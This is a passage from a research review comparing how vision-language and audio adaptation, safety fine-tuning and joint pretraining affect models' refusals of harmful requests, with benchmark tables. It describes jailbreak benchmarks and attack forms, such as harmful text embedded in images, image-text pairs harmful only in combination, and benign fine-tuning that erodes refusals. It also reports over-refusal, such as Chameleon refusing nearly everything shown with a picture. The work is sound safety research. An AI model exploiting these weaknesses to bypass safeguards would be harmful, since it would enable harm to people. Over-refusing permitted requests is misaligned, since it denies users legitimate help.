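Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, studied the loss of refusals directly. They started with LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a text model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and used the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to turn it into a model that also accepts images. To rule out harmful training data as the cause, they first removed every example flagged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 or by a detector of explicit images.

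They tested typed requests with SorryBench and with WildJailbreak, whose prompts are designed to get around refusals. For images they used FigStep, MM-SafetyBench (related pictures with harmful keywords added) and SIUO, which pairs pictures and text that are harmless separately but harmful together. They also used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The last column of the table shows over-refusal, measured on harmless typed questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. All figures are percentages.

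| Model | Added safety training | Harmful compliance, typed tests | Harmful compliance, image tests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat (text only) | None | 10.4 | – | 68.0 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-VL | None | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-VL | Image refusals, mixed into image training | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-VL | Image refusals, after image training | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
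| Tulu-2-VL | None | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| Tulu-2-VL | Typed preference pairs | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| Tulu-2-VL | Image preference pairs | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

Training on images raised compliance with typed requests from 10.4% to 54.4%. The encoder explanation can't account for this rise, because the typed tests contain no image to shift the activations. The training changed the language model's own weights. The model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and languages stayed at 51.4%, so refusals seem more fragile than other abilities. Over-refusal also fell sharply, which suggests that the model became more willing to answer in general.

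How much compliance rose depends on the test. The average for typed requests mostly reflects WildJailbreak, which has far more prompts, while on SorryBench compliance rose only from 6.5% to 26.2%. This helps to explain why Liu, Shang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B still refused nearly all typed requests. Image training seems to weaken refusals most for requests that were already hard to refuse.

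The 96.2% on image tests is very high, but subtracting 54.4 from it does not give the refusal gap, because the image tests contain different requests. No one can say how much image compliance rose either, because the original model couldn't take images.

Filtering the training data did not prevent the loss, but without an unfiltered run of the same model, we can't tell whether it helped a little. The harmless examples probably caused the loss because they always contained an answer. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in speech models, where harmless fine-tuning suppresses refusals even though the model can still detect harm.

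Lee and colleagues then looked for where the loss occurs. Earlier work had identified layers 6 to 14 as the most important for refusing. Freezing these layers during image training lowered compliance with typed requests from 58.6% to 41.3% (the baseline differs slightly from the one in the table), but compliance with image requests fell only from 97.3% to 91.5%. Freezing the layers below or above them did not help with either. The smaller effect on images fits a model that never learned to refuse them, but it also fits an encoder that maps images to representations where the old refusals don't work.

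Part of this result could come from the order of training, which developers can change without changing the design. An attached-encoder model gets its image training after its language model has learned to refuse, so the image training can erode the refusals, while a jointly pretrained model gets its safety training last. But developers can also do another round of safety training after attaching an encoder, and the fourth row of the table shows the results.

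### Adding refusals with images

For the supervised safety training, Lee and colleagues used VLGuard, a dataset of pictures with harmful and harmless questions and suitable answers. When they mixed it into the image training, compliance fell from 96.2% to 3.1% on the image tests but only to 44.8% on the typed tests, so the model now complied far more often with typed requests than with images. The requests still aren't paired, but this is striking evidence for the training explanation, because the encoder and the recipe for attaching it had not changed. The exception was SIUO, where compliance was still 39.5%. To refuse those requests, a model has to understand how the picture changes the meaning of the text.

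When they used VLGuard after the image training instead, compliance fell to 0.7% on both kinds of test, but the model also refused 73.2% of the harmless questions. Its average accuracy on three tests of image understanding fell from 64.3% to about 42%, nearly all because of one test, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy on the other two fell by 3 to 5 points, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers on that test rather than lost its ability to interpret images.

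The preference-based experiments used Tulu-2, which has the same architecture as LLaMA-2 but had no earlier reinforcement learning. The training raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. Typed pairs lowered typed compliance by 24 points and image compliance by less than 5, while image pairs lowered image compliance by 81 points. These results seem to support the training explanation, but the image pairs may have been stronger training data in general, because they also lowered typed compliance more than the typed pairs did.

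As a remedy, Lee and colleagues merged two models by averaging their weights:

θ(merged) = α · θ(safe) + (1 − α) · θ(capable)

The first model in the merge is the one trained on VLGuard last, and the second is a version with extra training on conversations about images. With α = 0.4, the merged model complied with 0.3% of typed requests and 0.7% of image requests, and scored 61.6% on image understanding. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because the researchers chose α using the same benchmarks. When they repeated the procedure with Vicuna as the language model, compliance was about 1%, but image understanding fell from 61.1% to 49.4%. Still, merging doesn't change the architecture, so attaching an encoder doesn't inevitably cause a very high compliance rate on images.

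### What the image examples teach

Wang and colleagues tested which features of the safety data matter. They fine-tuned four LLaVA models on VLGuard's roughly 2,000 training examples, mixed with 5,000 ordinary ones. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 96.4% to 0.2% on MM-SafetyBench and from 100% to 0% on FigStep. Replacing the harmful pictures with unrelated harmless ones hardly changed the results, except that one newer model still complied with 38.4% of FigStep. Replacing the detailed explanations with a one-sentence refusal also made little difference.

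Finally, they took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced the answers with refusals, and found that this too made the models much safer. They conclude that the models' safety was "not lost but rather obscured" by training in which every question got an answer.

Their measure makes the effect look clearer than it is, because it counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so a model that has only learned to produce such a phrase will score very well. They did check for over-refusal, however. After training on VLGuard and the ordinary examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 77% of harmless typed questions, down from 92%. When trained without the ordinary examples, it answered 52%.

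Those harmless questions were typed, and Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* that over-refusal was worse with images. They gave models trained on VLGuard a set of safe instructions, with and without a plain white image. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 18% of the instructions without the image and 42% with it. InternVL2.5-8B, another open attached-encoder model, refused 38% without it and 49% with it.

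This is the reverse of what Liu, Shang and colleagues saw in LLaVA-1.5, where a blank image made refusals disappear. Training seems to determine whether a meaningless image makes a model refuse more or less. The encoder may well put images in a separate region of the model's representation space, but the model can learn to refuse too little or too much there.

A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a developer could get one by making the model suspicious of images in general. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) argues that existing datasets teach a model which answer people prefer without teaching it when the picture matters. Work on individual neurons supports this view. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports 48 to 130 neurons per model that support refusals of typed requests, but only 0 to 9 that support refusals of images. The image neurons seem to respond to surface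 features of the test images. In Gemma 4 31B, whose backbone learned from images during pretraining, the search found none for images. The models may have learned image refusals from narrow data, or those refusals may be spread over too many neurons for the method to find.

### Text-only safety training that carries over

If models refused only in the modalities in which they were taught, safety training on typed requests would do nothing for images. Sometimes it does a great deal. The best-known example is Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, which they later published as *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*

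Unlearning here means training a model away from harmful answers, in addition to training it toward refusals. Chakraborty and colleagues minimized

*L* = −0.5 · *L*(harmful answer) + *L*(refusal) + *L*(normal behavior)

The negative sign makes harmful answers less probable. The second term makes refusals of harmful requests more probable, and the third keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. Training changed only the language model and left the encoder and connector frozen. The table gives harmful compliance for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent, as judged by Llama Guard. The two image tests are collections of prompts designed to defeat refusals.

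| Training | Typed requests | Image test 1 (Jailbreak in Pieces) | Image test 2 (miniJailBreakV) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning, typed examples | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Refusals, FigStep images | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Refusals, varied images | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

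Safety training on text examples alone stopped most compliance with harmful requests that included images, and it took about a sixth as long as training that also used images. On the first image test, LLaVA-1.6's rate of harmful compliance fell from 54.9% to 2.1%. The researchers' explanation is that every input eventually passes through the language model, so if the model learns not to write harmful answers, the form of the request shouldn't matter.

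They also conclude that image examples offer no benefit, but their table doesn't quite support this. The image versions that did badly used only FigStep, a small dataset. Varied image examples did about as well as unlearning on the first image test and not much worse on the second. They say that how much harmful content the examples cover seems to matter more than their modality.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, responded that the image tests were too easy. In many of them, the text already reveals the harm, so a model can refuse without looking at the picture. They call this visual safety information leakage, and count a harmful pair of text and image as leaking if a safety judge also rates the text alone as harmful. On four existing datasets, fewer than 1% of pairs were judged harmful with the image but not from the text alone.

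On leaky tests, Hu and colleagues also found that training on typed refusals worked about as well as training on image refusals. Typed refusals raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers on VLSafe from 25% to nearly 100%. On VLSBench, which pairs 2,241 pictures with harmless typed questions, models trained on images and text together did better than models trained on text alone. When Hu and colleagues reran textual unlearning, the resulting model repeated itself and scored zero on two general tests. Chakraborty and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy on questions about images, so the method may be sensitive to its settings.

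Leakage probably explains much of the transfer, but perhaps not all of it. Ding and colleagues trained three models on typed refusals or on VLGuard, then tested them on FigStep. They describe the typed words in FigStep as harmless. The table gives harmful compliance in percent.

| Model | None added | Typed refusals | Image refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.5 | 18.8 | 0.0 |
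| InternVL2.5-8B | 38.8 | 30.6 | 0.0 |

The 58.5 may be a copying error, since Ding and colleagues give the same value for the model's score on a general test. Hu and colleagues think the dataset behind FigStep does leak. With those reservations, refusals of typed requests carried over almost completely in LLaVA, mostly in Qwen2-VL and hardly at all in InternVL2.5. All three models have attached encoders, so having one doesn't by itself determine how well refusals transfer.

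The training method matters too. Preference training barely changed FigStep results in Tulu-2-VL (94.8% to 87.6%), while training LLaVA to imitate refusals nearly eliminated compliance. The preference training also had a weak effect on typed requests, so there may have been little effect to transfer to images. Lee et al., Ding et al., and Chakraborty et al. all took their typed examples from SafeRLHF datasets.

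There is less evidence for speech, and it is less encouraging. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning audio models on text-based safety data gave unsatisfactory gains and even made the models less safe when a request was only typed or only spoken. The variant that improved Qwen-Audio's safety most also refused 85% of harmless requests.

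The strict version of the training position is therefore false. A weaker version is more plausible, in which refusals taught in one modality partly carry over to others, and training on examples in the missing modality closes most of the remaining gap. About 2,000 such examples were enough in several models, at least on tests where the harm is easy to see.

### A frozen backbone

Lee and colleagues' results mix two effects, because image training changed the language model and added image inputs at the same time. Freezing the language model during that training separates the two effects. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes Phi-4-Multimodal, which was trained this way and takes text, images and speech.

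Microsoft first finished a text model of 3.8 billion parameters, Phi-4-Mini, including its safety training, and then froze it. It added an encoder and a connector for images, and another pair for speech. It also trained a set of low-rank adapters (LoRA) for each. An adapter leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *BA*. With typed input the model uses *W*, and with images or speech it uses

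*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

With this design, the model should therefore handle typed requests as it did before. Microsoft says that performance on pure text "remains unchanged", although its text safety scores for the two models differ slightly. The weakening of refusals to typed requests that Lee and colleagues found can't occur here. If Phi-4-Multimodal complies with harmful requests more often in speech than in text, changes to the original language-model weights can't be the reason.

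That leaves three possible causes: the encoder and connector may deliver the request in a form that does not trigger refusal, the adapters may have learned to answer everything, or the training may have lacked refusals in that modality. The speech adapter has 460 million parameters and modifies every attention and feed-forward layer, so the model processes spoken requests with somewhat different weights than typed ones. Training on harmless data could weaken refusals in the adapted weights *W*′, as it did in LLaMA-2-Chat, while leaving the original weights *W* unchanged.

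Without adapters, the same fixed network processes typed and spoken requests, so it would have to respond identically if both versions of a request reached it as identical vectors. Any gap would then come from a difference in the vectors, as people who blame the encoder argue. But developers also train the connector, and could train it on harmful requests until its vectors trigger refusals. So when the network is fixed, "the encoder maps the request to the wrong vectors" and "nobody trained the connector to map it to the right ones" describe the same failure, and differ only in what a developer should change.

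Microsoft included safety examples in its image training data and made spoken ones by running its typed examples through a speech synthesizer. The spoken examples contained no sounds other than voices and no attacks specific to audio. If missing safety training is the main cause, the gap between speech and text should be small for ordinary spoken requests, and Microsoft's own figures for the two are close. A more informative experiment would train the speech adapter twice, with and without the spoken refusals, and compare the gaps.

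A frozen design provides one more hint. *SafeMT* (2025), a benchmark of longer conversations, found that every model it tested except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision handled typed questions more safely than multimodal ones. Microsoft describes Meta's Llama vision models as keeping the core language model and adding new layers for images. In this case, an attached encoder didn't produce the usual gap, but one exception proves little, and the model may have been unusually poor with text.

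### Predictions for jointly pretrained models

These tuning experiments show that safety training can close most of the gap in models with attached encoders. All the models tested were of this type, so the experiments don't show whether joint pretraining would have closed the gap too. The two positions differ on only one kind of jointly pretrained model.

| Safety training given to a jointly pretrained model | If missing safety training is the main cause | If the attached encoder is the main cause |
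|---|---|---|
| None | High compliance in every modality, small gap | The same |
| Typed requests only | Low compliance for text, higher for images, clear gap | Low compliance for both, small gap |
| Typed requests and images | Low compliance for both, small gap | The same |

A jointly pretrained model without safety training should be very unsafe, but that wouldn't be evidence against joint pretraining. Emu3 may be an example, since *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) reports severe safety failures in it. If a commercial model reliably refuses harmful requests in every modality, its design isn't necessarily the reason, because its developer probably gave it safety training in all of them.

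The positions differ only in the middle row, and even there a small gap wouldn't show which is right. Typed refusals already carry over to images in some attached-encoder models, so a small gap might come from an effective training method rather than the design. A matched comparison of the two designs would therefore have to train the models on typed refusals only and test them with requests whose typed words don't reveal the harm.

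## The case that joint training moves the problem without removing it

Joint training might close the refusal gap and still leave a model about as unsafe as before. If a model handles text, images and sound in one internal space, its refusals should transfer more easily between modalities, but so should its weaknesses. A model that also produces images can do harm in a new way, which refusals learned for written answers may not cover. People who hold this position expect joint training to replace one safety problem with others, but they don't have to think attached encoders are safer.

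Refusals can carry over from text to other inputs. D'Incà and colleagues found that refusal directions computed from text also worked on images and videos, and Chakraborty and colleagues found that safety training on typed examples made a model refuse images too. How much carries over seems to depend on which modality is used for training. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained models away from harmful answers in one modality and tested them in the other. In LLaVA-1.5, harmful compliance on images was 0.4% after training on text, while compliance on typed requests was 13.9% after training on images. The results also varied with how each model combined images and text, and much of the benefit of text training disappeared when the request was written inside a picture.

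All three of the models they tested had attached encoders, so whether joint training helps refusals cross more easily is still an assumption.

### Shared weaknesses

*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that closer alignment between text and audio inside a model lets weaknesses in text carry over to audio. This is a good reason to worry about the model's overall safety, but the paper's own mathematics shows that it explains the refusal gap poorly.

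Let *P*(text) be the probability of a harmful answer when a set of requests is typed, and *P*(audio) the probability when the same requests are spoken. Let δ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the internal representations of the spoken and typed versions. Then

|*P*(audio) − *P*(text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

The left side is the size of the refusal gap. With δ = 0.02, the gap can't exceed 10 percentage points. (With δ at 2 or more, the limit is at least 100 points and tells us nothing.)

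The inequality limits the gap in both directions. If the model complies with 60% of typed requests and δ is 0.02, it must comply with at least 50% of the spoken ones. If it complies with 2% of typed requests, it can comply with at most 12% of the spoken ones. The closeness that Chen and colleagues call a curse is therefore also the fix that follows from the encoder explanation, and whether it helps or harms safety depends on how well the model refuses typed requests.

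A shared weakness can raise harmful compliance while shrinking the gap between input types. Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful typed requests and 25% of harmful spoken ones. If aligning speech more closely with text raises spoken compliance to 40%, the model is less safe, but the gap (spoken minus typed) goes from −15 points to zero.

The effect does not require joint training. Chen and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, δ = 0, the system transcribes speech and passes the transcript to a text model. Such a system has no joint training, yet it inherits every weakness of the text model if the transcripts are accurate. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, the paper's main example of a newer design, also began by training an audio encoder to fit a language model they held fixed.

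### Damage from later training

Sharing refusals across modalities could also make them more fragile. Developers and users often fine-tune a finished model for a narrower purpose, and if refusals are shared, harmless training in one modality might weaken them in the others.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* offers some evidence about this. The researchers fine-tuned three speech models on harmless material, mainly spoken factual questions. They froze the audio encoders and trained only low-rank adapters in the language model. They tested the models on harmful requests in synthetic speech, including 520 from AdvBench, a standard set, and used a classifier to judge the answers.

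The damage was sometimes large. Kimi-Audio complied with 4.6% of the AdvBench requests before training and 87.1% after training on the quarter of the questions whose meaning was closest to harmful requests. This kind of training mostly preserved general ability. In the versions tested, accuracy on a set of spoken reasoning problems changed by about 5 points or less.

The researchers also trained the other two models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, on written transcripts of the same questions, keeping each model's settings the same. They also measured how the training affected refusal inside the network. Like Wei and colleagues, they computed a direction between the average activations of requests that the original model had refused and those it had answered, but they pointed it toward refusal. The refusal signal is how far the activation at a request's last input token points along that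 direction. The table gives results for training on the closest quarter of the questions, and its refusal signals are approximate.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Harmful compliance, spoken requests (%) | Refusal signal at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | None | 7.7 | 186 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio | 20.2 | 34 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Text | 2.1 | Close to 186 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 0.2 | 310 |
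| Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio | 9.4 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Text | 16.4 | 42 |

Training on audio reduced refusals in Audio Flamingo 3, but training on text did not. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both reduced refusals, and text reduced them more.

The researchers attribute the difference to what happens after the encoder. Audio Flamingo 3 has a two-layer connector that they say compresses audio into a narrow region far from text, so training on text has little effect on how the model handles speech. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output to the language model without compressing it, so speech and text overlap and training on either disturbs the same refusals. If they are right, separation between modalities gives some protection that is lost when a design brings them together.

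I would not put much weight on the explanation, for several reasons.

The internal measurements for Qwen2.5-Omni are especially weak. The original model had answered only one of the 520 requests, so one of the two averages used to compute its refusal direction comes from a single example. The refusal signal also doesn't match the model's behavior. Text training left it slightly stronger than audio training did (42 against 37) but produced more harmful compliance. The behavioral results are uneven too, with compliance of 9.4%, 12.5% and 2.7% when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni on 25%, 50% and 75% of the audio. The two models also differ in more than their connectors. For example, the learning rate was five times higher for Qwen2.5-Omni.

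Even a solid result would be weak evidence about joint pretraining, because both models keep audio encoders from the Whisper family, which OpenAI developed for speech recognition. It also wouldn't directly measure the refusal gap, because the researchers gave the harmful requests only as speech. The same text training may have weakened Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals of typed requests even more than its refusals of spoken ones, in which case the gap would have shrunk.

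Sharing between speech and text also helped restore refusals. When the researchers added a typed instruction to refuse harmful requests, compliance with the spoken AdvBench requests fell below 1% in badly affected versions of all three models, including Audio Flamingo 3, whose representations of speech are supposedly far from those of text.

The effects of training on harmful material also spread between modalities, but only partly. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which has an attached encoder, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it ordinary questions on other subjects. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and only the worst of three answers to each question counted. The average was 71 for questions about images and 41 for questions in text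 alone. These scores suggest that damage from image training reaches text in a weakened form, even with an attached encoder. The 30-point difference isn't a refusal gap, however, because the two sets contained different questions and none of them were harmful requests.

### Harmful images as outputs

Unified models, which produce images as well as understand them, can do harm in ways that a text-only assistant can't. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, testing 15 models on *UniSAFE*, a benchmark of 6,802 items covering seven kinds of task. In four of the tasks, the model produces an image: generating one from a typed prompt, editing a picture, combining two pictures, and editing over several turns. In the other three, it produces text in response to a request that is typed, written inside a picture, or split between a picture and a typed question.

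Lee, Cho and colleagues began each item with a harmful output and worked backward to requests that could lead to it. Three language models judged the results, and their averaged ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.96. The benchmark makes it possible to calculate a second kind of gap:

output gap = harmful compliance rate for image outputs − harmful compliance rate for text outputs

The table compares it with the refusal gap for some of the models. Compliance rates are percentages, and the gaps calculated from them are in percentage points.

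| Model | Typed request, image output | Typed request, text output | Request written in a picture, text output | Output gap | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 20.2 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 7.6 | −9.9 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 54.5 | 46.1 | 12.3 | −8.4 |
| BLIP3-o | 61.6 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 13.9 | −0.2 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | 50.3 | 22.6 | 13.8 | −27.7 |
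| Show-o | 60.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 45.1 | −15.5 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 43.1 | 42.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Most of the models were more likely to produce harmful images than harmful text. The pattern is weaker in the averages across all seven tasks, where Nexus-GEN, UniWorld-V1 and (by about a point) OmniGen2 had lower rates for images than for text. The researchers suspect that open models often misunderstand the harder editing instructions and produce something harmless instead.

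The output gap and the refusal gap are different quantities, and here they usually go in opposite directions. All 13 models that produced text complied with harmful requests no more often when the request was written inside a picture than when it was typed. A developer's model could have a serious problem with image outputs without having a refusal gap.

The small refusal gaps aren't evidence of good safety training, though. Lee, Cho and colleagues saw no sign that the open models refused anything, and a model that never refuses can't refuse less often when the request is in a picture. Some of the negative gaps probably arise because the models read text in pictures poorly. Show-o's average risk rating for requests written in pictures was exactly 1, on a scale where a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1, so it apparently answered every request harmlessly. The typed instructions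 were also written to sound innocent, so this test differs from one with openly harmful requests.

Some of the output gap could come from content, because the image and text tasks have different targets and partly different categories of harm. For example, only the text tasks cover cybersecurity and scams, and only the image tasks cover copyright and the use of people's likenesses. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* also found the reverse gap for BAGEL, which was safe on 64% of unsafe requests for images but only 39% of questions with unsafe text.

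The two commercial systems, both from 2025, show why an output gap needn't come from pretraining. For Gemini 2.5, the researchers used one model for images and another for text, so the gap is a difference between two models. Most of GPT-5's refusals of text requests came from the model itself, but the surrounding system blocked every image request that was refused. OpenAI seems to protect the two outputs differently, and its protection for images worked less well.

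At least nine of the open models build on an existing language model or vision-language model, so they weren't jointly pretrained. BLIP3-o, for example, keeps Qwen2.5-VL-7B frozen and trains a separate image generator, and its rates on the text tasks are within about a point of Qwen2.5-VL's own. *UniSAFE* is good evidence that adding image generation creates new risks, but it can't show whether joint pretraining creates or reduces them.

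*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether refusals learned through text cover images, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. The researchers first taught Janus-Pro to draw feet when given a very rare phrase, then trained it to refuse requests that mentioned feet in ordinary words. It refused 89% of the ordinary requests but only 24% of those with the rare phrase, averaged over three training runs that varied a lot. The model could still draw feet well, so the training had tied refusal to certain words without removing the ability to produce the image.

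This problem may not be specific to images, since a text-only model might also refuse a subject under its usual name but discuss it under a code word that the safety training missed. The same paper's other experiments give stronger evidence that images pose a distinct problem. Aerni and colleagues trained Janus-Pro and another unified model, Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the faces accurately but did little better than chance when asked about the same people's hair or eyes. The researchers trained only the language model in each case, so the knowledge was in the shared part of the network, but the models still couldn't put it into words.

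That result is awkward for the position as a whole, because the argument about shared weaknesses depends on what a model learns in one modality being available in another, while the argument about image outputs depends on it often being unavailable. Both could be true if modalities share more of the model when it processes inputs than when it produces outputs. But then "one internal space" is too simple a description, and someone who predicts trouble from joint training should say which parts of the model they expect the modalities to share.

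### What would refute the position

The claim that joint training only moves the problem is hard to refute, because a critic can always look for another place it might have gone. A fair test would have to name those places in advance. The arguments above suggest three: compliance with harmful requests in every input modality, harmful outputs, and how well refusals survive later training.

The test would also need the same kind of matched models as a test of the encoder explanation, including one that began as a finished text model. Shukor and colleagues' matched models are unsuitable because all of them were trained on text and images from the start.

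For inputs, researchers could use something like *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which converts 972 requests into 24 forms each, using various combinations of text, images, video and sound, and scores how consistent a model's safety is across them. Like a small refusal gap, a high consistency score wouldn't be enough on its own. For outputs, researchers would need to request the same harmful content as text and as an image, which *UniSAFE* does not do.

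The position would be wrong if the jointly trained model had a smaller refusal gap, complied no more often in any modality, had no larger output gap, and kept these advantages after the same harmless fine-tuning. Joint training would then have removed part of the problem. The position would also be wrong if joint training left the refusal gap as large as before, because then the problem would not have moved.

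## Tests of open image models trained jointly from the start

Few open models clearly count as jointly pretrained, and researchers have tested only two of them, Chameleon and Emu3, on a broad set of harmful requests. Chameleon almost never gives a harmful answer, while Emu3 usually does. A gap in refusals between typed and image requests would be hard to see at either extreme, so tests that give newer models the same requests in both forms are better evidence of what causes it.

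### How Uni-SafeBench works

Both results come from Uni-SafeBench, the benchmark in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*. It contains 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. In four of them, the model is asked a question about a picture, and the harm is in the words, in the picture, in both, or only in their combination, depending on the task. In the other three, the model is asked to write something harmful, generate a harmful image, or edit a harmless picture into a harmful one.

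The researchers adapted many of the requests from older datasets. Typed requests come from AdvBench, harmful pictures from HADES, and harmful questions about harmless pictures from VLSafe. They tested 16 models: two text-only models, three that accept images but don't generate them, and eleven unified models, two of them commercial.

A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judges the answers. It first summarizes the aim of the request, then rates each answer twice. The first rating uses that summary and labels the answer unsafe, safe or a refusal. This catches advice that is dangerous only in context, such as instructions to disconnect a wire when the picture shows high-voltage equipment. The second rating uses only the answer and labels it safe or unsafe, to catch content that is objectionable whatever the user wanted. An answer must pass both ratings to count as safe.

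The judge agreed with human experts on 94.4% of the ratings made with the summary and 93.7% of those made without it. Agreement was lowest (79.9%) on edited pictures seen without the instruction, where people also disagreed more.

The researchers repeated part of the judging with a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which rated 31.2% of answers unsafe in context, compared with 23.3% for the smaller judge. The increase was uneven. For Bagel, a unified model, the share of unsafe answers rose only from 46.3% to 49.0% for typed requests, but from 31.4% to 42.0% when both the words and the picture were harmful. If the larger judge is right, the published figures make some models look safer with pictures than they are. But the smaller judge matched human experts on 90% of answers in that picture task, so the larger one may be too strict.

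### Two joint models at opposite extremes

The table compares the two jointly pretrained models with three attached-encoder models. The last column is accuracy on MMBench, a test of ordinary questions about images that the researchers used to measure usefulness. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Design | Safety training | Safe answers | Explicit refusals | Usefulness with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
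| Chameleon | Jointly pretrained | Yes | 99.3 | 82.7 | 24.5 |
| Emu3 | Jointly pretrained | None described | 38.8 | 1.7 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL Base | Attached encoder | No | 61.6 | 26.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL Chat | Attached encoder | Yes | 84.5 | 38.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attached encoder | Yes | 92.6 | 15.3 | 84.5 |

Emu3's score is slightly inflated compared with those of the other four models, which were tested only on the five tasks that call for a written answer. Emu3's score also includes image generation, where 70.8% of its outputs were safe even though it refused no requests. On the five written tasks alone, its safe rate works out to 33.4%.

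Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Emu3* that they pretrained the model from scratch, first on text and images and then with video added. They used the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 but did not start from a pretrained language model. This contradicts Uni-SafeBench, which lists "Llama-8B" as Emu3's backbone, implying a text model with images added later. A separately trained tokenizer turns each 512-by-512-pixel image into 4,096 discrete tokens, much as Chameleon's does.

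The same report describes Emu3's post-training in some detail. For image generation, the developers fine-tuned the model on attractive pictures, then trained it on people's preferences about visual appeal and how well pictures matched their prompts. For image understanding, they trained it on pictures with text and then on questions and answers. They mention no safety training for either task.

Emu3 is therefore a good example of a jointly pretrained model without refusal training, and its low score doesn't help decide between the encoder explanation and the training explanation. Its developers have since released Emu3.5, which they pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens of interleaved images and text (Emu3.5 Team, 2025), but Uni-SafeBench does not cover it.

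Chameleon's score has the opposite problem. Its developers did give it safety training, but it seems to refuse almost anything that comes with a picture. When the picture and the question were harmful only in combination, Chameleon refused 93% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5, which understands images far better, refused 13%. Chameleon is much more likely to have refused regardless of the content than to have recognized a subtle danger that Gemini missed.

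The researchers call this indiscriminate refusal and cite its usefulness score of 0.245. That score is only indirect evidence, because MMBench measures correct answers, and a model can fail by misunderstanding pictures as well as by refusing to discuss them. Uni-SafeBench contains no harmless requests that sound harmful, so it can't distinguish refusal from misunderstanding. Chameleon is more useful with typed questions, scoring 50.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 35.2% for Emu3.

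The judge rated 99.8% of Chameleon's answers to the harmful typed requests safe, but recorded explicit refusals for only 45.6% of the requests. Some of the rest may be irrelevant answers, which the judge counts as safe, and some may be refusals it failed to detect. In a separate test with 80 typed prompts, Rando and colleagues found that Chameleon refused 77.5% and gave unsafe answers to 2.5%.

### Comparing inputs within each model

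A model's overall score combines all its tasks, so it doesn't show gaps between input types. The next table gives the percentage of safe answers for three of the tasks separately and adds Janus-Pro, a unified model built on a text backbone.

| Model | Harmful typed request, no picture | Harmful words, harmless picture | Harmless words, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
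| Emu3 | 17.3 | 24.9 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL Base | 64.8 | 61.0 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL Chat | 97.8 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 98.7 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 63.5 | 46.0 | 32.3 |

Emu3 was unsafe with both typed requests and harmful pictures, and if anything slightly worse with typed requests, so its low overall score reflects a general failure to refuse rather than a gap between text and images. Chameleon was safe with both. All four models built on a text backbone were less safe when the harm was in the picture, by 9 to 31 points.

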